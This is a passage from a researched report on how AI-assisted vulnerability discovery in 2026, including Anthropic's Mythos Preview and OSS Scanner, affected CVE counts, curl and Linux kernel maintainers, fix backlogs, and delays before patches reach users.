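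This is limited evidence about AI in general, because other AI tools had already searched curl before Mythos Preview did. Over the previous eight to ten months, those tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes, probably a dozen or more of them for confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg also thinks that AI tools are much better than the older kind of analyzer, and expects any project that has not used them to have a great many undiscovered flaws.

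Mythos Preview had not found all of curl's flaws either. In late August, Stenberg reported that both it and Codex Security were finding nothing more in curl. AISLE then sent 29 reports, and within days curl's maintainers accepted six of them as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Fort, who reported them, works for AISLE and has an interest in the comparison, but the maintainers judged the reports.

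In November curl received 45 reports from OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans projects that sign up and leaves most of the checking to them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that by November 9, when 34 of the reports were public, the maintainers had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and not yet assessed nine. daniel.haxx.se's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the later verdicts on all 45. Five were low-severity vulnerabilities, so the maintainers apparently reversed at least one of their six early confirmations. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong, with advice that would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

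VulnCheck sees the curl results as a reason to doubt Anthropic's figure for the share of its findings that are real, which had reached 94.2%. But that figure covers findings that outside firms had reviewed, whereas curl did its own checking. The curl results are also close to that figure, since 41 of the 45 reports, or 91%, described a real problem, though only 11% described what curl's maintainers call a vulnerability. The model rated 44 of the 45 as low severity, so it had not exaggerated the severity much either. The maintainers disputed whether such small problems belong on the severity scale at all.

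### Why reviewers and maintainers disagree

Reviewers mainly ask whether the code does something wrong when it receives a certain input. Maintainers also ask whether an attacker could supply that input, and whether such an attack falls within the program's threat model, the set of attacks they intend the program to resist.

Suppose Pictor has a function that resizes a picture, and its volunteers say in the documentation that programmers must never pass it a negative width. A model passes it a negative width, the memory-error detector stops the program, and a reviewer confirms that the error is real. The volunteers reply that the width comes from the programmer and never from a stranger's image, so an attacker can't trigger the error. They would say the same about an error in code that no product can reach in normal use.

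Anthropic (2026) says on its dashboard that its count of true positives includes real bugs that a maintainer may decline to fix because they fall outside the threat model or affect code that is not typically reachable. The count also includes flaws that someone else had already reported. Anthropic therefore recommends treating it as only one indicator and calls the number of fixes more reliable, although fixes take a long time to appear.

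The maintainers' verdicts are an imperfect standard too. What counts as a vulnerability is partly a policy choice, and curl's maintainers have raised their threshold for low-severity ones, so some reports they rejected in November might have earned a CVE a year earlier. Maintainers of a library also cannot know every product that includes it. If one photo app lets its users type in the width, Pictor's harmless bug becomes a vulnerability in that app.

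### Two exploited flaws out of 442

By November 9, VulnCheck had traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic and found evidence that attackers had exploited two of them, or 0.45%. One was in Ghost, software for publishing websites, and let visitors read a site's database without logging in. It scored 9.1 out of 10 for severity.

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy had evidence of exploitation for about 0.9% of all CVEs. At that rate, about four of the 442 flaws would have been exploited, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about a quarter of the time. Attackers have also had years to use many of the older CVEs, so one would expect a lower rate among recent flaws. The count of two therefore gives no good reason to think that the flaws Anthropic found are more or less attractive to attackers than others.

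The count is even weaker evidence about severity. If a researcher finds a flaw first, the maintainers fix it, and most users install the fix before the details come out, few attackers will have the chance to use it, whether it scores 3 or 9.8. The wolfSSL flaw could have let criminals impersonate a bank, and an absence of attacks would show only that the fix came in time. The count is better evidence about harm so far, and there it does weigh against the more alarming predictions. But it covers only flaws that have a CVE. If an attacker has independently found one of the thousands that Anthropic is still keeping secret, an attack using it would not appear among the 442.

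## How much has the flow of reported flaws grown, and how much of that is due to AI?

The 442 flaws that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic are a tiny part of those the software industry published in 2026. The public catalogue gained about 100,000 CVEs between January and mid-November, more than twice the total for all of 2025.

### When the total passed 100,000

The date on which the number of CVEs published in 2026 passed 100,000 depends on who was counting. VulnCheck wrote on November 9 that 93,450 had been published that year. Four days later the firm's count was 100,222, as Cornelißen reports in *100.000 CVEs* (2026), but the tracking site CVE.ICU had only 97,664 the next morning. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a table built from the CVE program's records, shows 106,057 at the end of November.

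All of these figures count records published since January 1. Epoch AI's monthly totals imply about 94,000 by November 9, which is close to VulnCheck's first figure. VulnCheck's second figure is harder to match, because reaching it would require almost 1,700 new CVEs a day, three times November's average. Microsoft, Adobe and others released large batches of fixes that week, which partly explains the high rate. VulnCheck may also have used a slightly outdated total on November 9, or later included records that others leave out. At November's average pace, Epoch AI's count passed 100,000 around November 20, so the reported date for that milestone is right to within about a week. Counts for 2025 range from 47,801 to 48,185, a difference too small to affect the comparison.

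Most of the growth came after June. From January to April, the number of reported flaws was 27% higher than a year earlier, only slightly faster growth than the 20% rise in 2025. *The Mythos Hype Index* (Kjoelen, 2026) could fairly say in May that the predicted surge had not arrived. The number of flaws reported each month then rose from 7,815 in June to 17,001 in October, and barely rose in November.

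Google's threat analysts counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August, as Greig reported in *Google* (2026). Their count doubled, while Epoch AI's nearly tripled over the same months. Google's count is higher than Epoch AI's in January and lower in August, so its analysts may date some flaws differently, perhaps by the first public notice instead of the CVE record.

### Serious flaws at 21 organizations

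A total can grow because people publish more trivial flaws, so Epoch AI also counted the serious ones. It took the CVEs issued by 21 organizations: 17 large vendors, such as Microsoft, Apple and Oracle, and four open-source projects or foundations (Linux, Mozilla, Apache and OpenSSL). It kept the flaws rated high or critical, using the organization's own score where there was one, and grouped them by month of publication.

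Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) put the June total of serious vulnerabilities at around 1,500, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. (A short description of the same finding gives about 1,300, but 3.5 times the old record of roughly 440 is 1,540.) Organizations revise severity scores after publication, and a later Epoch AI update (2026) raised the old record to about 490 and the June total to about 1,550. On those figures, June was a little over three times the old record and July, with about 2,500, was about five times.

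The measured growth depends heavily on which organizations are counted. Epoch AI's table shows 4,125 high and critical flaws in June across all organizations that issue CVE numbers, only 1.4 times the earlier record of 2,926, set in March. That total did not come near three times the March record until October. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* criticizes analysts who pick a set of issuers, add up their numbers and announce a spike.

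Epoch AI chose well-known organizations because less reputable sources submit noisy records, which seems reasonable. Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon were among the companies with early access to Mythos Preview, so if the model was responsible for the growth, one would expect an early jump among large vendors. But these companies can also best afford more searching of any kind, so the jump could have other causes.

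### Microsoft's monthly releases

Microsoft publishes most of its fixes on the second Tuesday of each month, which makes its numbers easy to compare. It averaged around 100 fixes a month in late 2025, according to *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs, 2026). The June 2026 release had 206 fixes, and July's had 622. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs, 2026) reported nearly 1,000 in September and more than 1,400 in October. October's release alone had more fixes than all of 2020, the previous record year, when Microsoft fixed 1,261 flaws.

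| Month of 2026 | All CVEs | High or critical | Microsoft's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 7,815 | 4,125 | 206 |
| July | 9,756 | 5,421 | 622 |
| September | 14,922 | 7,748 | nearly 1,000 |
| October | 17,001 | 8,492 | 1,413 |
| November | 17,223 | 7,995 | 1,093 |

Each Microsoft figure is the number of vulnerabilities fixed in one scheduled release, so the figures are comparable, though sources differ slightly in their counts. The October totals in Kovacs (2026), *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*, and Antipov (2026), *1411 дыр, 70 критических. Обычный вторник в Microsoft окончательно отменяется*, differ by two. Antipov counts 70 critical flaws that month, and Krebs counts at least 78.

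Windows machines install fixes in bundles, so a release with fourteen times as many fixes does not give customers fourteen times as much work. It is not fourteen times as urgent either. Wilson (2026), in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little*, points out that some flaws in a release are easier to exploit than others, and only 63 of November's 1,093 were critical.

### Why so few flaws carry an AI's name

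Microsoft credits AI with helping to find this many flaws, but very few CVE records credit it. VulnCheck's 442 are 0.47% of the 93,450 CVEs it had counted by then. Garrity compiled them from CVE records, advisories on the code-hosting site GitHub, the notes attached to changes in Linux, and Anthropic's ledger, and checked advisories by hand. Anthropic gives a total of 733 as of November 2, but that figure includes both CVEs and GitHub advisories, and one flaw can have both. Even 733 separate CVEs would be 0.8% of the year's total.

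These figures are meant to capture what Anthropic reported, so they miss much of what other companies find in their own products with Anthropic's models. *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) describes an internal Microsoft presentation. According to the presentation, Mythos Preview found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" flaws in April in SharePoint, a program for sharing documents. Those 231 flaws, from one product in one month, are more than half the number VulnCheck could trace to Anthropic in seven months.

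When Microsoft fixes a flaw its own staff found, the public record may name an internal team or nobody. Rapid7's *Patch Tuesday May 2026* (2026) notes that a Microsoft team called WARP, which first appeared in the credits in April, had found several critical flaws by May. Rapid7 speculated that the team knows a great deal about AI-powered research. Outside researchers don't have to name their tools either, and the credit field accepts any text. A search for "OpenAI" in GCVE's *Vulnerability Credits* returns 27 different wordings. Most of the common ones name a person or a team, and one names a model and its settings.

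Credits therefore set a floor, and a very low one. A rough way to get a larger figure is to ask how many CVEs 2026 would have brought if the growth of the year before had simply continued. From January to November 2025 there were 42,369, and the total had been growing by about 20% a year:

excess = 106,057 − (42,369 × 1.20) ≈ 55,000

The excess is 52% of the CVEs published in those eleven months of 2026, and nearly nine-tenths of it dates from July or later. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told The Register that AI drives "a majority of what we're seeing". If AI caused nearly all of the excess, it would account for about half of the CVEs, which is just about consistent with his claim. AI's contribution could also be larger than the excess, because AI tools had already contributed to the growth in 2025 and may have found flaws in 2026 that people would otherwise have found. It would be smaller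 if something else caused much of the rise.

### What else could have raised the total

Some of the entries counted toward 2026 describe flaws that became known years ago. GitHub and VulnCheck expanded their cataloguing and filled in missing records from earlier years, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026), which summarizes a forecast by FIRST. The CVE program has also let more organizations issue CVE numbers, and the tracking site Zero Day Clock attributes part of the growth to that.

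Neither change can explain the jump at the 21 organizations on Epoch AI's list, because VulnCheck is not among them and GitHub is included only for flaws in its own products. A vendor on the list could have started to publish flaws it used to fix quietly, and that would be hard to detect from outside. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux maintainer, complained in the summer that other vendors report only the flaws they feel like submitting.

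Linux developers, by contrast, assign CVE numbers very freely, on the grounds that "any bug could be a security bug", as jericho.blog's *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean* (2026) recounts. This inflates the total. Kroah-Hartman counted 2,308 Linux CVEs in the first half of 2026, about 7% of the catalogue's growth in those months. But Linux began issuing its own numbers in February 2024, so the policy was already part of the baseline.

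Severity ratings provide some evidence that the surge in reported flaws does not consist of minor bugs. They are weaker evidence that flaws have become more serious, because vendors mostly grade their own. In Epoch AI's table, the share of low-severity entries rose only from 3.3% in 2025 to 4.1% in 2026, while the high and critical share rose from 41% to 50%. Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026), by contrast, reports that the share of critical flaws has roughly halved. The two sources may use different ratings or starting years.

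New software also brings new flaws, and AI now writes a lot of it. OpenClaw, a recently released AI agent, had 495 CVEs in the first half of the year, more than VulnCheck had traced to Anthropic by November. Many programs that people generate with AI for a single purpose never enter the catalogue, so their flaws increase the danger but aren't counted. The monthly number of CVEs quadrupled between January and November, certainly faster than the world's stock of software grew.

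The timing of the rise fits AI in general better than any one model. Poleg's *Critical and high severity cybersecurity vulnerabilities from major vendors* shows that the count for 20 large vendors was already rising in February, two months before the Mythos announcement. Anthropic and its partners had used Mythos Preview before April, and other AI tools were finding many flaws by then, so the early rise is not evidence against AI as a cause.

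Empirical Security offers the best evidence on the skeptical side. It fitted a growth curve to the monthly counts and found that the rate for the whole catalogue changed in October 2022, before language models could do this work. Of the 100 busiest issuers, only 24 had sped up measurably in the previous 18 months. Others had held steady or declined, and VulnCheck had been accelerating ever since it began to publish. But the analysis was done in July, before the steepest part of the rise, and issuers need time to turn a discovery into a record. It shows that growth had other causes before 2026, but it can't explain what happened afterwards.

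AI-assisted searching therefore probably accounts for most of the excess, partly because the models improved and partly because companies searched harder. The public records do not contain enough information to calculate a percentage.

### More danger or more repair

In *AI Vulnerability Finding*, published in November, Schneier (2026) quoted a calculation that 100,000 newly reported flaws in a year would add about 26% to the all-time total, and he agreed that this was alarming. A reader replied that the flaws had been there all along and that people were now fixing them faster than ever.

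Microsoft's monthly count includes only flaws that come with a fix, so all 1,413 flaws in one release had fixes. Mozilla likewise found and fixed 271 bugs for a single version of Firefox. According to FIRST's report, as summarized in APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), more vulnerabilities do not necessarily mean more risk.

Some CVEs are published before a fix exists. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* found that the fix came first in about 86% of cases. If that share held in 2025 and 2026, roughly 15,000 of the CVEs published from January to November 2026 had no fix at publication, compared with about 6,700 in all of 2025. The number of fixes and the number of flaws left open to attack would then both have more than doubled. The CVEs that do come with a fix also add to the supply of N-days, which are publicly known flaws that attackers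 can still exploit on unpatched systems.

The CVE count is least useful for judging whether maintainers are keeping up. A flaw usually enters the catalogue only after somebody has checked it, and often only after somebody has fixed it, so thousands of reports can wait in private without adding to the count. Help Net Security says a dip in published counts often means people went on vacation or fell ill. If maintainers became so overloaded that they handled fewer reports, the number of CVEs could fall while the backlog grew.

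## Are software maintainers falling behind?

Few projects publish how many reported flaws they have yet to fix. Anthropic publishes this number for the flaws its models find, on the dashboard of its flaw-finding program. The dashboard's latest figures are from November 2, 2026, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) still quoted them on November 30.

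### From 37,966 candidates to 629 fixes

| Stage | Findings | Share of all candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates the models produced | 37,966 | 100% |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 17% |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 | 16% |
| Reported to maintainers of 680 projects | 5,087 | 13% |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 10% |
| Patched upstream | 629 | 1.7% |

Reports reach maintainers by two routes, so a finding does not have to appear in every row of the table. An outside firm reproduced 1,862 of the reported findings, judged their severity and wrote the reports. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 straight to maintainers without that check and warns that they may include false alarms.

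Most of the gap between candidates and fixes lies before any maintainer sees a report:

never reported = 37,966 − 5,087 = 32,879

reported but not fixed = 5,087 − 629 = 4,458

Of the candidates without a fix, 88% had never reached a maintainer. Many of these may be false alarms or duplicates, since a candidate is only a crash or a suspected flaw. But even if only half are real and distinct, there were more than three unreported flaws for every reported finding still without a fix.

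The outside firms cannot review candidates as fast as the models find them. By August 26 the firms had reviewed 5,008, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). Over the next 68 days they reviewed 1,368 more, about 20 a day. In roughly the same period, the models added nearly 12,000. At 20 a day, the firms would need almost four years to get through the 28,365 candidates that they have not reviewed and Anthropic has not sent out, even if the models found no more.

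Confirmed flaws can also wait to be reported. The firms had passed only 1,862 of the 6,009 confirmed findings to maintainers. Some of the rest are duplicates or flaws the maintainers already knew about, but Anthropic says it is also holding back many real ones because it lacks the capacity to report them.

Maintainers' workload is part of the reason for this queue. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that the company agrees on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it a large number of findings. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), its staff also consider how many reports a project already has when deciding whom to contact. So some of the 32,879 unreported candidates are waiting for busy maintainers, but the dashboard's totals don't show how many.

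### The backlog after a report arrives

When the dashboard opened in May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings. The figures since then show maintainers fixing more flaws and still losing ground:

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with reports | 281 | 680 |
| Findings reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched upstream | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over 164 days, the share of reported findings with a fix doubled from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. The total number of reported findings grew by about 21 a day, and the number of fixes by about three. Maintainers received more than 21 reports a day, because Anthropic removed many duplicates from November's total after reporting them.

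Not all of the 4,458 are late. Some had arrived only days before, and others will never get a fix because they are false alarms or the maintainer considers them harmless. Anthropic also counts only the fixes it knows about. But its policy at the time gave maintainers 90 days, and on November 16 the company said that some high- and critical-severity flaws had passed that deadline without becoming public. It gave those projects another 30 days. It did not say how many flaws were overdue or how many of those had already been fixed.

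Anthropic is shortening its deadlines for flaws reported from January 1, 2027. Maintainers will have 30 days if the severity is high or critical and 45 days otherwise. Anthropic says it is making the change because different models now find the same flaws more often, so a flaw is less likely to stay private for months. It admits that this may put more pressure on maintainers, and it promises to include a patch or workaround where it can.

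### What VulnCheck's criticism gets right

VulnCheck examined the same program on November 9, and Garrity wrote that it looked like a "staggering failure". His numbers come mostly from Anthropic's ledger, which lists each finding the company has reported or plans to report. An entry begins as a date and a hash, a string of characters computed from the finding's details, so that outsiders can later check that those details haven't changed. Anthropic adds severity ratings after sending the report and names the project only when the disclosure window closes.

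Garrity counted 217 entries marked as fixed, only 15 more than on September 8, although the models had produced 11,813 more candidates in the meantime. He also counted more than 1,650 duplicates and 419 entries that Anthropic had withdrawn.

The ledger lists 217 findings as "fixed" and the dashboard lists 629 as "patched upstream" on the same date, so Anthropic must be counting different things. Anthropic defines a finding as "patched upstream" if a patch has landed since the report was sent, whether or not the maintainer replied, but its glossary doesn't define "fixed". Most likely Anthropic uses "fixed" only for findings whose details it has published, which it normally does at least 45 days after a patch. At the average pace since May, that delay would account for only about 145 of the 412 findings that make up the difference. Slow publication could explain the rest, since Anthropic has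 admitted that it has not published some reports whose deadline had passed.

If this explanation is correct, the 15 new "fixed" labels measure how fast Anthropic published details in those eight weeks. At the average pace, maintainers would have fixed about 180 flaws in that time. Garrity's own work also suggests that 217 is too low. He traced 442 published CVEs to Anthropic, and most CVEs come out after a fix.

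The comparison with duplicates fails for a different reason. In the ledger, Anthropic uses "duplicate" for a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of its own. When a finding repeats an issue that was already known, Anthropic withdraws the entry, so those cases are among the 419. The duplicates are therefore little evidence that other people were finding and fixing flaws while Anthropic's reports sat waiting, as Garrity took them to be, though they do help in estimating how many different flaws are left to find.

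Garrity's central complaint holds by either figure. Maintainers had fixed 12% of the reported findings according to Anthropic and 4% according to the ledger, and findings are accumulating much faster than fixes. Garrity divides fixes by all 37,966 candidates, which is a fair way to judge the program as a whole but unfair to maintainers, who have seen only 13% of the candidates.

Garrity was also right to ask why the share of reviewed findings that proved real rose from 90.8% in May to 94.2%. Duplicates cannot lower that share, because Anthropic counts them as real. New reviews cannot explain the whole rise, because between August 26 and November 2 the number of confirmed findings grew by 1,433 while the number of reviewed findings grew by only 1,368. Anthropic or the firms must have changed at least 65 earlier verdicts, or removed some rejected findings from the total.

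### OSS Scanner skips the human review

Anthropic launched OSS Scanner in October in response to its shortage of reviewers. Projects that sign up get the model's reports by email as soon as a scan is done, with no person checking them first. The reports have no publication deadline unless someone at Anthropic later validates them, and a project can pause them at any time.

*Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an early trial in which professional testers assessed 97 findings in 48 projects that Anthropic's model had rated high or critical severity. The testers accepted 85, judged 11 to be real but already known or repeated, and rejected one. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation said that AI reports had been "appalling" about 18 months earlier, but that Anthropic's were now as good as those from people and sometimes better. He said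 a working exploit helps most because an engineer can use it to verify the flaw right away.

Curl's experience was less happy. Its maintainers enrolled at the end of October, and early on November 5 they received a single email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg writes on daniel.haxx.se that he entered the 45 into curl's public tracker over several days to soften the effect on the team. By November 18 the maintainers had assessed all 45 and classed most as ordinary bugs. They had dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems but had not started on the other 23 bugs.

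For curl, OSS Scanner moved the checking from Anthropic's contractors to the maintainers. Stenberg is not sure that refusing the service would have saved work, because he thinks other people with AI tools would probably have found the same problems and reported them one at a time. He may still reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial. Anthropic acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed. It built OSS Scanner for projects that can keep up with verified reports of high- and critical-severity flaws and want more, so the service is a poor fit for the projects that are furthest behind.

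### How curl went from fake reports to too many good ones

In September 2025 curl was getting three or four security reports a week. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes a security team of seven experienced maintainers, one of whom usually replied within an hour. Several of them then studied the report, which took from hours to days. Most reports turned out not to describe a security problem.

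A growing number of the reports were made up. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a talk Stenberg gave in October, includes one that attributed a flaw to a function that does not exist and contained a fake debugging session for a crash that never happened. Curl paid rewards for real flaws at the time, which gave people a reason to send in whatever a chatbot produced. The team stopped the payments on February 1, 2026.

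The fake reports mostly disappeared, and accurate ones took their place in much larger numbers. This was harder on the team in one respect, because a maintainer can quickly reject a report about an invented function but has to think about a plausible one. Stenberg says better reports take more time and each still needs hours to days, though the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem. Some people have told him to ignore anything written with AI. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) replies that the reports are typically correct, so ignoring them would leave curl's users vulnerable.

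His weekly newsletter describes a backlog that kept refilling. In *Daniel's week* (September 13, 2026), he had emptied the inbox, with 13 confirmed vulnerabilities, but half a dozen new reports then arrived. By *Daniel's week* (October 9, 2026), the total for the coming release had reached a record 24, in a cycle two weeks shorter than usual. The curl project released the fixes on October 14. Ten days later, according to *Daniel's week* (October 24, 2026), the team already had 13 more vulnerabilities and had been receiving about 10 new reports a day.

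Ten reports a day is roughly 20 times the rate of a year earlier. If each report took only four hours to assess, the curl team would need five people working full days on assessment alone. That week was unusually bad, but Stenberg (2026) wrote during it, in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, that every key maintainer felt overloaded and that he expected no relief for months.

In response, since October 26 the curl team has required people to submit low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help assess them and check the proposed fix. Stenberg concedes that attackers will also see these flaws slightly earlier, but he considers that acceptable because the flaws are minor, and over 90% of submissions in recent years fell below high severity. Curl can't simply dismiss the smallest flaws, because a reporter can appeal within the CVE program and get an identifier from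 somebody else.

The curl project has not fallen behind on fixes. It repaired a record number of vulnerabilities on schedule, and in *Daniel's week* (September 25, 2026) Stenberg counted at least 166 bugfixes in 23 days. AISLE helped by reporting 160 ordinary bugs, with explanations and many ready-made patches, and one of its researchers had become curl's fourth most active contributor of the year. The maintainers have kept the backlog down by working at a pace that Stenberg doubts they can sustain. Most of that work is reading and judging reports.

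Curl is examined more closely than most projects, but Stenberg's October talk presents the flood of reports as a problem for everyone and lists more than two dozen other projects, including Python, Django, Wireshark and the Linux kernel. It also quotes Contrast Security's calculation about an AI scan of a large business application. The scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take $128,000 worth of an engineer's time, about 400 times the price of the scan, not counting any fixes. Contrast sells security products, but its half-hour estimate is less than curl's maintainers need for a typical report.

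### The Linux kernel fixes three times as many

The kernel's maintainers have published more about their repairs than about the reports they receive. In August, Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable versions, published a chart of the CVEs fixed in each release. The Russian report *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026) gives an average of about 500 for versions 6.9 to 6.19. The count passed 1,000 with version 7.0 and 1,500 with 7.2. A new version comes out every nine or ten weeks, so by 7.2 the developers were fixing more than 20 a day.

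Many of these flaws are probably minor, because the kernel's developers assign CVE numbers freely. The counts also include only fixed flaws, and a project can triple its fixes while its backlog grows. Still, the counts show that the kernel's capacity to fix flaws has grown.

The bigger strain seems to be sorting good reports from bad. *L'efficacité des LLMs pour la recherche de vulnérabilités* (Samuel, 2026) summarizes a talk in which Kroah-Hartman said that a quarter to a third of reports from even the best models are false, and that only someone who knows the code well can tell which. That is far higher than the 6% of Anthropic's findings that the outside firms rejected. The difference may come from filtering, because Anthropic has a second agent check each finding, whereas anyone with any model can write to the kernel's developers. The developers now ask people to send a fix with each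 report, which screens out some false reports and shifts part of the work back to the finder.

Large companies also do some of the checking. Intel's product-security staff, for example, confirmed several flaws that AI-assisted analysis had found in the kernel's driver for Intel graphics chips. A small library has no such company to check each part of its code.

It is unclear whether the Linux kernel's maintainers are catching up. A headline in Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* quotes maintainers as "completely overwhelmed". In November, Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, suggested that the flood of patches might have peaked, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). But the test version he was discussing was large, partly because it contained code he had been too busy to include a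 week earlier. Kroah-Hartman expects maintainers to be busy for about 18 months.

### What Mozilla and Cloudflare have that volunteers lack

Mozilla fixed 22 Firefox vulnerabilities that Opus 4.6 had found, and a single later version fixed 271 that Mythos Preview had found. Those 271 fixes are more than 40% of the 629 that Anthropic has recorded across 680 projects. The two counts may treat minor bugs differently, but the contrast between Firefox and the 680 projects is too large for that to explain much of it.

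Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found about 2,000 bugs in its own systems. This is weaker evidence than Mozilla's because those bugs may not all have been fixed. EconoTimes reported on November 30 that Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. "Issues" may include wrong settings and outdated software as well as flaws in code, so that number can't be compared with Mozilla's.

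Mozilla's obvious advantage is money, which lets it move paid engineers from new features to repairs for a few weeks. A volunteer with a day job has only evenings for this work. Stenberg says that open-source projects are understaffed and underfunded, and that the number of maintainers is not growing as fast as the number of reports.

Organizations that search their own code can control when the findings arrive. Cloudflare can stop a scan until its engineers have caught up. Curl can pause OSS Scanner, but it can't control when strangers send reports, and they have sent 10 a day. The people at Cloudflare who receive the findings also usually know how the company runs the program and which inputs a stranger can reach, so they can quickly decide whether a bug is a security problem. The maintainers of a library, by contrast, have to consider every product that might include it.

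### Which stage holds up which project

In small volunteer projects, assessing reports is likely to take longest. Suppose that Pictor's two volunteers each have six hours a week for security work, and that each report takes eight hours of work to assess. Assessing a batch of 45 reports, like curl's, would take them 30 weeks. A tool that wrote every fix instantly would not shorten that unless it also made the reports quicker to assess. Assessment is also what exhausts curl's team, even though it has more people and experience.

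The kernel has enough developers to triple its output of fixes, so its main limit is probably the time of the few people who can tell whether a reported flaw in a particular part of the code is real. Mozilla had enough staff to assess and fix hundreds of reported flaws. For Firefox, the slower step may now be getting the fixed version onto people's machines.

Hundreds of other projects may not know they have a problem, because Anthropic has not yet reported its candidate findings about them. If Anthropic hired enough reviewers to clear that backlog in a few months, the findings would go to maintainers who have so far fixed about one in eight of those they received.

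## Why do fixes reach users late, and what happens when they are rushed?

A fix protects only the machines it is installed on. Pictor's volunteers repaired their code on June 1, but the hospital remained vulnerable for another 105 days. Several groups had work to do in that time, and most could not start until someone else had finished.

### From repaired code to a protected machine

A fix first has to go into a release, a numbered version that others can install. Many projects release changes together on a planned date, so a finished fix can wait for weeks. In an open-source project, anyone can read the fix while it waits.

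Many users stay on an older version because a newer one might change something they depend on. They need a backport, the same fix adapted to that version. Nisimi, of the security firm Orca, told Bressers that a scan of public projects had found thousands of missing backports, though some may be false alarms or harmless. The maintainers mostly knew they had fixed a vulnerability, since their notes on the change often cited a security advisory. Only a maintainer knows which old versions a project still supports, so someone has to remember each backport, and small teams would rather work on features. Some projects had created a label for fixes that needed backporting but never used it.

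The manufacturer of each product that contains Pictor then has to know it is there and adopt the repaired version. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey of 308 people who work on security. Of the organizations and projects surveyed, 60% said AI coding tools had increased the number of outside components in their code, and 16% said the opposite. Teams review the components that other components bring with them only about half the time.

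Finally, the organization that runs the product has to test the update and install it. When the Linux Foundation asked why fixes are delayed, the most common answer was the risk of breaking something (28%), followed by a lack of time (22%). Among teams with a dedicated person or group for AI threats, 43% fix most new alerts right away, compared with 23% of other teams. Only 30% of teams have such a role, so about 29% of all teams fix most new alerts right away. The role itself may not explain the difference, since an organization that can afford one can probably afford more engineers too.

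Some devices never get the fix, so they stay vulnerable for as long as they are in use. The maker of a digital picture frame that contains Pictor, for example, may have gone out of business or built the frame with no way to receive updates.

### How far installation lags behind attack

Qualys, which sells software for managing vulnerabilities, analyzed more than a billion records of how 10,000 organizations dealt with flaws on CISA's known-exploited list over four years. The volume of critical vulnerabilities grew 6.5-fold, and the share still open after 7 days and after 30 days rose.

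Those organizations may still be fixing far more flaws than they used to. If the share they fixed within 30 days fell from 60% to 50% while the volume grew 6.5-fold, they would be fixing more than five times as many flaws in that time, but about eight times as many would still be open after 30 days.

Qualys also traced 52 prominent flaws for which it had a full timeline of the attacks. Attackers exploited about 46 of them (88%) faster than organizations fixed them. For half of the 52, attackers had a working exploit before the flaw was public, so installing fixes faster could not have prevented the first attacks. Attackers were also faster on about 20 of the other 26, and there faster patching could have changed the result. That is a large share, but Qualys chose famous cases, and the typical exploited flaw may be less urgent.

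### A published fix shows attackers where to look

An attacker who wants to use Pictor's flaw after June 1 can download the code from before and after the repair and list the lines that differ. The new lines compare a picture's stated size with its real size, so a picture with a false stated size must have caused some harm before the repair. The attacker makes such a picture and tries it on both versions. If it crashes only the old version, the attacker has found the right flaw.

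Specialists have worked this way for decades. But a release can contain hundreds of changes, and finding the one that fixed the flaw took skill and patience. A language model can read every change and test each guess automatically. The best models can already do nearly the same task for most of CyberGym's flaws using only a written description, and the fix itself is usually a better clue. They would still have to turn the resulting crash into an exploit.

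Fixes to open-source software are often visible before users can install them. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarizes an argument by Anil Madhavapeddy that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit. This weakens embargoes, in which a project keeps a flaw secret while it prepares a release. A backport gap, in which a fix has not been applied to older versions, is worse because the clue stays public and nobody is preparing a release for those versions.

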